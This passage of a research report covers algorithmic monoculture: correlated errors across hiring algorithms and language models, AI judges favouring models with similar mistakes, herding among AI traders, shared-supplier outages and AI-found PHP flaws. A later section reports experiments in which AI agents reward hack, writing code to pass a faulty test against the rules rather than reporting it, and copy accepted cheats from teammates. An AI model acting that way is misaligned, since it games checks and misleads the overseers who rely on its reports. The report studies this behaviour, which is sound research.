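The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whom Peng and Garg cite on this kind of exclusion, make a moral case against it that doesn't depend on the total. They begin with a single employer who rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces. They think this is foolish but doesn't in itself wrong the applicant, because an arbitrary rule serves the employer's own aims badly, and employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. Racial discrimination does wrong the applicant, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

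Creel and Hellman think an arbitrary rule becomes objectionable when it operates across a whole sector. An algorithm may learn an accidental pattern, for example because the few graduates of one college in its training data all happened to be poor employees. If most employers use that algorithm, other graduates of the college lose access to much of the job market. A loss that large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A rule that predicts performance has some justification, though perhaps not enough. The harm can persist even if the algorithm passes the usual tests of fairness between groups, because the people it misjudges need not share a race or sex.

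One objection is that rejection everywhere is sometimes deserved. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of aspiring lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. Human recruiters who share the same prejudices can also all reject the same people, although Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. When bias is this uneven, an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may still be treated fairly by another.

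The matching model complicates the objection that a shared algorithm leaves some people with no opportunities at all, because independent judgement can be worse for some of them. An applicant at the 30th percentile has a 30% chance of a job under the shared algorithm and none under independent judgement. The objection is stronger if the wrong is unjustified exclusion. About 125 people from the top half go without a job under the shared algorithm, compared with about 14 under independent judgement, and low value to employers can't explain their exclusion.

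It is also unclear who commits the wrong if each employer is entitled to use a poor tool. Creel and Hellman direct their remedies at the pattern as a whole. They would have governments break up dominant vendors but doubt this would be enough, because rival vendors often train on the same data. They also suggest adding some randomness to the decisions.

### Measuring homogenization

The 2022 measure by Bommasani and colleagues, which compares observed with expected rejections everywhere, is designed to detect this pattern. For k systems it is:

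H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (failure rate of system 1 × … × failure rate of system k)

For example, if three systems each fail 20% of people and their failures are independent, all three should fail the same person 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. If all three fail the same 4% of people, H is 4% / 0.8%, or 5. A failure can be a wrong decision or, where nobody knows the right decision, a rejection.

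Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected share because inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance. Even so, H is hard to compare across systems with different error rates. Three identical systems share all their errors, but their H is 25 if each fails 20% of people and 2,500 if each fails 2%.

A high H doesn't prove that the systems share a component, because unrelated systems can fail on the same hard cases. Suppose one applicant in five is hard to judge, and three systems with nothing in common each fail on 60% of the hard cases and 10% of the others, or 20% overall. Their failures are independent within each group, but all three fail on 0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or 4.4%, of applicants. If their failures were independent across all applicants, that figure would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, so H is 5.5.

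Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined the same problem in two newer measures of agreement between language models, whose baselines mostly allow for each model's accuracy but not for how hard the questions are. They used the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called HELM, and of 451 models to 11,994 harder questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. To allow for difficulty they used item response theory, a method from educational testing:

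Chance that model j gets item i right = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Any correlation that remains between two models' errors counts as monoculture.

Adding difficulty to the baseline lowered the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The paper also proves that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however similar the models are, some sufficiently flexible baseline treats the answers as independent.

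The amount of excess correlation measured also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models in the HELM data, they found almost no excess correlation, even though these models probably share designs and training data. If every model in a group fails the same questions, the method counts those questions as hard, so monoculture is hardest to measure when all the models share the same failures. Excess correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They saw the same effect with 40 similar programs trained to predict people's incomes.

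Jo and colleagues take the Hugging Face data as evidence of some real monoculture. The models clustered by developer and model family, and differences in subject knowledge didn't explain the clusters. The researchers think the HELM data are inconclusive. They recommend that analysts choose a diverse set of models, justify in advance what the baseline may explain away, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

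That choice of baseline depends partly on how the finding will be used. Someone trying to show that a shared vendor caused the rejections needs to rule out difficulty as another explanation, though the distinction makes no difference to the rejected applicant. Difficulty may also have a shared cause, for example if people like the applicant are missing from the data that all the systems learned from.

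### Training models that fail on different people

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Their work is purely mathematical. If a model trained on a random sample of data has probability q of misjudging a particular person, the probability that k models trained on separate samples all misjudge that person is q to the power k. With three models and q at 20%, this is 0.8%.

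If the models must share one sample, success depends on where the errors come from. Some come from gaps in the data. Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a group of qualified people with unusual backgrounds. A sample of 100 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case every model trained on it may reject the whole group, and training more models on it doesn't help. The chance of missing the group falls to 5% with 300 past applicants and 0.7% with 500.

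Let γ be the highest acceptable chance that all k models fail a given person, and let ε be the error rate allowed for each model. Cohen and colleagues' first theorem shows that if k is less than 1/(2ε), and each model exceeds that error rate with probability at most γ/(4k), then in some learning problems some person needs at least on the order of log(1/γ) times the usual amount of data. This holds for every training method, but it describes the worst case.

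Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as the starting point, and repeated training can reduce these. The second theorem concerns methods that are *pointwise replicable*. This means that if two runs use the same random choices but different samples, they give a particular person the same result with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, and k runs use one sample with fresh random choices each time, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of sample:

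Chance that all k models fail the person ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

For q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three models, the limit is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. The method is chosen for consistency but still produces varied models, because if the sample hardly affects the result for a given person, that result must depend on the random choices. When q is low, most of those choices lead to the right answer, so several fresh runs will rarely all be wrong.

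Replicable training needs a lot of data, however, and Cohen and colleagues say that giving each model its own sample is usually more efficient. Splitting a fixed amount of data can also reduce joint failures, although each model then learns from less. If the class of possible models includes a perfect one, two models trained on separate halves fail together at a rate of order d/n, where n is the size of each half and d measures the complexity of the class. One model trained on all the data and used twice can have a higher error rate, of order (d/n) × log(n/d).

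Buying the same pretrained model from one developer can undo much of this benefit, even if each firm adapts the model with its own data. Suppose there is an even chance that the pretrained model is good or bad for a certain applicant. If it is good, no firm's version misjudges her. If it is bad, each version independently has a 40% chance of misjudging her. Each version still has a 20% chance of misjudging her overall, but the chance that three versions all do so is half of 0.4³, or 3.2%, compared with 0.8% if each firm had started from its own pretrained model.

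### When sharing helps

The clearest benefit of sharing an algorithm is accuracy, because few employers could afford to build a tool as good as a large vendor's. Suppose three employers replace separate tools that each misjudge 20% of good applicants with a shared one that misjudges 5%. A good applicant who applies to all three then gets an average of 0.15 wrong rejections instead of 0.6. But the share of good applicants whom all three wrongly reject rises from 0.8% to 5%, assuming the old tools erred independently. The shared tool is better if every wrong rejection does similar harm, but may be worse if most of the harm comes from being rejected by all three. Beale and colleagues found the same trade-off for banks.

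Sharing a model also spreads costs and improvements. Bommasani and colleagues point to BERT, an early language model that improved results across the field because so many researchers built on it. Similarly, one repair to a shared model can correct an error for every user, whereas ten separate models with the same flaw would need ten repairs. But someone has to notice the error, and users have to receive the update. An error is harder to notice when all the hiring tools make it, because no employer will see a competitor succeed with the people it turned down.

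### What the models leave out

The two hiring models assume that all employers want the same qualities. If firms value different strengths, as they often do, Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do more harm because it gives less weight to what suits each firm. Their model also treats errors as random and leaves out bias against particular groups. Neither model accounts for rejected applicants losing skills or giving up looking for work, so neither captures the long-term effects of repeated rejection.

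Both models also compare complete sharing with complete independence. Real recruiters read the same CVs and went to similar schools, so their judgements are already correlated. Replacing them with a shared algorithm will therefore probably change less than the models suggest. Employers may also combine an algorithm's score with an interview, which restores some independence.

The hiring models describe ordinary operation, in which the algorithm's accuracy stays the same, so they can't show how much damage a faulty update or a cyberattack would do by suddenly making a shared algorithm worse for everyone. The limit of 2 on lost welfare also does little to bound that damage, because it compares the firms' choices with the best use of whatever advice is available, and all of that advice might have become bad at once.

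## Experiments on shared errors and on behaviour spreading between AI systems

The hiring and banking models assume a correlation between failures, which experiments can measure. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues used their homogenization measure to test whether systems built from the same parts tend to fail the same people.

Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform in tests on three algorithmic fairness datasets. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an auditor who compared only group averages would have missed part of it.

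Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) makes outcomes more uniform. They adapted CLIP for images and RoBERTa for language, and were surprised to find that sharing didn't always have this effect. Linear probing, which leaves the shared model unchanged and trains only a simple final layer, consistently led to more uniform outcomes than fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself. Firms that build on language models today often change only the instructions they give the model, a lighter kind of adaptation that these experiments didn't cover.

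### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used records from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Rate if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
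| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rate understates how often independent models would agree, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Suppose that on every HELM question, 75% of wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that err independently would then agree 59% of the time when both are wrong (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), almost exactly the observed rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally likely.

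Some pairs of models agree too often for tempting wrong options to be a likely explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A firm that bought both models to get a second opinion would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

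The measure is also limited when applied to hiring, because it counts only questions that both models get wrong and so doesn't show how often they err on the same ones. If the only options are to accept or reject, two models that both misjudge an applicant have always made the same mistake. The relevant figure is how often they misjudge the same applicants.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and compared some of these ratings with ones they made themselves. They measured each model's errors as differences from the human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because any quirk in a human rating shifts both models' measured errors in the same direction.

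### Do errors become more alike as models improve?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after they controlled for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. On HELM, their fitted agreement rate for two models from different companies is 60% if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. The rise is smaller on the Hugging Face data, from about 40% to 45%.

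Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer, right or wrong. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should agree 65.3% of the time (0.8² for right answers plus 0.2²/3 for wrong ones). If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. With only two options and equally accurate models, the simple version equals r, the correlation between their failures.

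Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. On both question sets, similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy.

Differences in question difficulty could produce such a rise even if no model's errors were linked to another's. Suppose weak models guess at random on four-option questions, while strong models get 95% of the easy half and 45% of the hard half right, and pick a wrong option at random when they err. Similarity would then be 0 between two weak models and 0.17 between two strong ones, because both strong models do worse on the hard half. Errors in the answer key would add to the effect, since the best models would all give the same correct answer and be counted as sharing a mistake.

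Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explained why similarity between models rises with capability. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty wasn't a significant part of the explanation. Jo and colleagues, using data partly from the same leaderboard, found lower correlations after adjusting for difficulty. This suggests that difficulty matters more than the earlier check indicated, but it doesn't show that the rise with capability disappears, because the result concerns the level of correlation.

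Among models released up to early 2025, there is moderate evidence that more capable models make more similar errors. Two teams found this pattern using different measures, but they relied partly on the same leaderboard. Neither could vary capability alone, so overlapping training data might be the cause instead. Extending the finding to the models of late 2026 is extrapolation, because no one seems to have repeated either study on them, and these tests are mostly too easy for them.

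Even if the pattern continues, better models may share fewer wrong answers in total. Suppose two older models each err on 40% of questions, both err on 25%, and give the same wrong answer on 45% of those. They share a wrong answer on about 11% of all questions. Two newer models each err on 10%, both err on 7%, and give the same wrong answer on 75% of those, or about 5% of all questions. But someone who checks one newer model against the other would miss about half of the first model's errors, compared with 28% for the older pair.

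### Similar answers to open-ended questions

People also use language models for advice, plans and drafts, where many answers are acceptable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists.

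Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but a revised version of the paper describes these lower figures as only a reference for the scale, because two answers to the same request will resemble each other anyway. Some answers also shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

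For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Real repetition therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison implied. Jiang and colleagues' test also compared answers from the same model, so it is weaker evidence that different models give similar answers.

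The content of the answers is more direct evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% among 43 of the original models. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study by Wenger and Kenett, which compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike.

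Instructions can make models' answers less similar. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 34% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, down from 48%. The correlation between two firms' systems may therefore depend on the instructions each firm gives as well as on the models they buy.

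### From shared errors to consequences

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see how correlated ratings would affect applicants. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the 20th power) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. The comparison with random ranking exaggerates the effect of using language models, because human recruiters' judgements are also correlated.

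The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, a single shared model made firms worse at finding the best applicants but gave successful applicants more choice. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work under a shared model, and about seven times as likely under random ranking. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate, and in this market the gain in accuracy mattered more.

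Shared errors may do more damage when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark that mistake as correct, so a company that relies on AI to check AI will tend to miss the errors they share.

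These experiments give good reason to doubt that buying from different vendors guarantees independent errors. They can't show how much harm follows in practice, which also depends on what other checks employers use, how many decisions rely on the models and how easily people can get those decisions reversed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the tests described so far, each model answered alone, so the similarities came from common exposure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied contagion through shared files and chats. The behaviour it tracked, reward hacking, means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 experiments, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent was one session of a model and was counted again in each round. About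 16,000 of the agents ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules forbade writing code specially to pass that test and required agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

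A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, which is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for Luna is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Contagion can't explain the difference, because the Luna agents had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced a similar jump in another experiment to a single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and weren't given the sentence. Some of the apparent social influence is therefore a response to badly designed instructions, which would affect every agent that received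 them.

An accepted cheat might spread because agents take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. Even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

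Vaid studied how cheating spreads over longer distances by building networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code was labelled as accepted. On one programming problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

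The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but 11% of the 191 agents free to choose in each network is about 21 agents. Many of the early cheats must therefore have started independently of it, perhaps because agents saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. On the other problem in the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

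Models also differed greatly in how readily they copied. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In a network, such an agent would act like the well-funded bank in the chain of loans, but it would protect its neighbours only if they could not copy a cheater elsewhere. This resistance may not hold for every Claude model or setting. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

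Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The experiments show that bad behaviour can pass between current AI agents through ordinary shared work, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating. Anthropic has begun to study interactions between agents but still reports a lot of uncertainty about what those interactions look like at scale.

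### Herding among AI traders

Financial regulators worry about a milder form of copying, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the market. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals.

In the experiment, traders buy or sell an asset with a starting price of 50. An event may change its true value to 0 or 100. Each informed trader sees earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In one version, everyone knows that the event has happened, so the price fully reflects earlier trades and it is always best to follow the signal. Four older models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon did so in 61% of decisions on average, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the event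 has only a 15% chance of happening, and only the informed traders learn whether it has. The models followed their signals 97% of the time in this version, and the professionals 51%. The models did not herd in either version.

Their restraint was partly a mistake. When the event is uncertain, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so copying them can be profitable. In one case, the price was 62 after a run of purchases, and a model valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, ignoring the information in those purchases. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either signal.

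In an updated version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that when the models were given guidance on maximising profit, they herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 in the experiment's currency. Banks would presumably tune their trading systems for profit too, so the untuned models are a poor guide to how those systems would behave. The models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signals fell to 51%.

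Hansen and Lee note that they didn't study the effect of many traders using the same model. Their design gives each trader a separate signal, and trades stay varied when traders follow their own signals. If the traders instead asked one model to interpret the same news, they could all make the same mistake, like the employers that share a hiring model. A test for herding would miss this because no trader would have copied another.

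Experiments with whole markets of AI traders have had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices mostly stayed near the asset's fundamental value, without the booms and crashes common among human subjects, but the AI traders' final holdings were more alike than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put fourteen frontier models into a simulated auction market and found that they reproduced well-known human biases, with measurable effects on market stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran markets of six traders for fifty periods and found that different models behaved very differently. It suggests that earlier simulated markets may have looked calm because their traders were too similar. If so, those markets are a poor guide to ones that mix many models.

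## Failures observed in deployed AI and shared software

Laboratory tests show that AI systems can make the same errors, but they do not show whether products in real use fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this question, compared nine commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. Three services judged whether a text was positive or negative, three read emotions in faces, and three recognised spoken commands. Other researchers had run the services every year from 2020 to 2022 on the same eleven datasets, totalling about 522,000 items.

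On all eleven datasets, the three competing services all failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets. Its last column gives the product of the three error rates, which is the rate of shared failure expected if errors were independent.

| Test items | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
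|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 27%, 35%, 38% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| Spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Film reviews | 14%, 22%, 48% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Food-delivery reviews | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% |

Switching to another service does not always help a user when the best one fails. Both competitors also failed on 59% of the spoken-digit items that the best service got wrong, but on only 32% of the film reviews it got wrong.

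Improvements to single services did little to fix the items that every service got wrong. Toups and colleagues looked at cases where a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, only 10% of the newly corrected items were ones that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those the service could have corrected. Amazon's service, for example, cut its error rate on the delivery reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. But among the reviews that both competitors got wrong, it corrected 78 and newly failed on 78 others, so the number that all three services failed stayed the same.

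The services may fail together partly because some items are hard. In one set of face images, each labelled by ten people, the services failed together more often on images that the people disagreed about, but they also did so on some that nearly everyone labelled the same way. For difficulty alone to explain the overall pattern, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared data and designs explain part of the rest, but the companies disclose too little about their services for researchers to test this.

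The same researchers compared two skin-cancer models with two dermatologists on 656 images that biopsies had confirmed as malignant or benign. The dermatologists' failures overlapped even more than the models' did. However, the models' joint failures were concentrated on the darkest skin, where the rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than if the models had failed independently. The dermatologists' joint failures showed no such pattern. The comparison is very small, but it is a reason not to assume that replacing people with AI always makes errors more correlated.

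These services are several generations old, so their error rates are now of historical interest. The items also came from test collections, and nobody knows how many real users tried all three services and found that none worked.

### Rejections in hiring records

In pymetrics hiring data from December 2018 to December 2022, 35,712 people applied to exactly four positions. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of them were rejected from all four, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rejection rate.

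Most of the excess probably comes from different models that weigh the same game results in similar ways. Applicants play the vendor's games once, and pymetrics reuses the results for any other application within 330 days. An applicant who plays badly therefore carries that result to every employer that uses the vendor during that period. Some employers also shared a model (42 models served more than one employer), but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two companies.

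For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such applicants in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

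The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the fictional CVs to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers who judge independently will still tend to reject the same weak candidates, which could explain part of the excess among real applicants. The experiment does make it less likely that large employers reject the same people for arbitrary reasons when they don't share a vendor.

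Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models, so none would have been rejected by all 495. But people apply for only some jobs, and when the researchers limited each applicant to a plausible range, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

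### How few suppliers firms depend on

The best official figures on shared suppliers come from finance. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked 118 firms to name their top three suppliers of cloud computing, AI models and data. The three most-named suppliers in each category received 73% of the mentions for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The share for models was 18% two years earlier.

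These are shares of mentions, so they don't show how much firms rely on each supplier. If every firm had named three model suppliers, a combined share of 44% for the leading three would mean that each appeared on 44% of firms' lists on average. If every firm had named only one, the average would be about 15%.

A new edition of the survey came out in October 2026, with responses from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms listed. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems and 53% of those firms considered highly material, meaning important to their business. Two years earlier, they provided 35% of highly material systems. The regulators warn against direct comparison because the firms and questions changed, but a rise that large probably reflects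 some real growth in dependence.

Few of these firms let AI act alone. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% were using agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. People therefore still have a chance to catch most shared errors before they take effect, although a person who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may catch few mistakes.

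Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. At least 33% of firms must therefore have used both OpenAI and Google. A second supplier gives a firm a substitute if the first goes offline, but it protects less against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Of the regulators surveyed, 48% also used OpenAI's models, so a supervisor that relied on AI to check a bank's work could miss the same errors as the bank.

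### When a shared supplier fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' Windows computers. A mismatch in the number of data fields made CrowdStrike's software read memory outside the permitted range, and because the software runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many machines were crashing every time they started, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost the use of their systems.

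The CrowdStrike outage came from common exposure to one faulty file. No crashed computer passed the fault to another, so cutting the connections between companies would not have helped. Microsoft estimated that the file hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that other people depend on. A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and checked the results, about 85,000 would have crashed.

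The CrowdStrike failure did not involve AI, but AI companies also update models that many customers share. Customers can often stay on an older version of a model for a while, which gives them some protection that CrowdStrike's customers lacked for the type of file that caused the failure.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 combined common exposure with contagion. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Northern Virginia. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database had already begun to fail, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. The failure spread through links inside Amazon, while outside customers such as Snapchat and Lloyds Bank went down because they all depended on Amazon.

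Four weeks later, on 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude because of a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of about a fifth of all websites. A company that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both, because the two seemingly separate suppliers shared a weak point. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to tell human visitors from automated ones. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that the model needs, and the software that handles web traffic crashed when the file exceeded a fixed limit. The fault lay in the ordinary software around the model rather than in the model's judgments. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours, and Cloudflare needed almost six to restore everything.

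### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, a danger arising from the capabilities of AI models affected PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. The risk was highest in a common set-up where a malicious request could take effect before any of the website's own code ran.

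The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP's source code. Weeks later, Google's security team Wiz independently found the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

Accounts differ on how much the AI discovered. Constantin describes the flaws as first found by AI. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers had already found several worrying bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that the maintainers knew of the problem. Most likely, people had noticed at least part of the weakness, and researchers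 working with AI then turned it into a working attack. If so, old lists of bugs that experts judged harmless have become more dangerous, because the experts based that judgement on how much skill and time they expected an attacker to have.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of websites use PHP, half of those have an exploitable set-up, and 40% of the exploitable ones are still unpatched when attacks begin. Then 14% of all websites are open to attack (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). If only 7% of websites used PHP, the same attack would threaten 1.4%. The capability of AI models affects whether a working attack exists and how soon, and therefore how many sites have had time to patch. The number of sites at risk also depends on how many use the shared component. Rules on cyber offence, a risk named in the EU's Code of Practice, can address the models, but they don't change the web's dependence on PHP.

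Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol. When one model helps two groups find the same flaw within weeks, a criminal group with access to that model might find it as well. Defenders had only a short head start this time. Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

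Many websites went down together, mostly because their operators feared an attack. Popular AI (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that the shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. The episode resembles a bank run caused by a common shock, but the operators' caution was more useful than a run because a site can't be attacked while it is offline, whereas a withdrawal weakens a bank.

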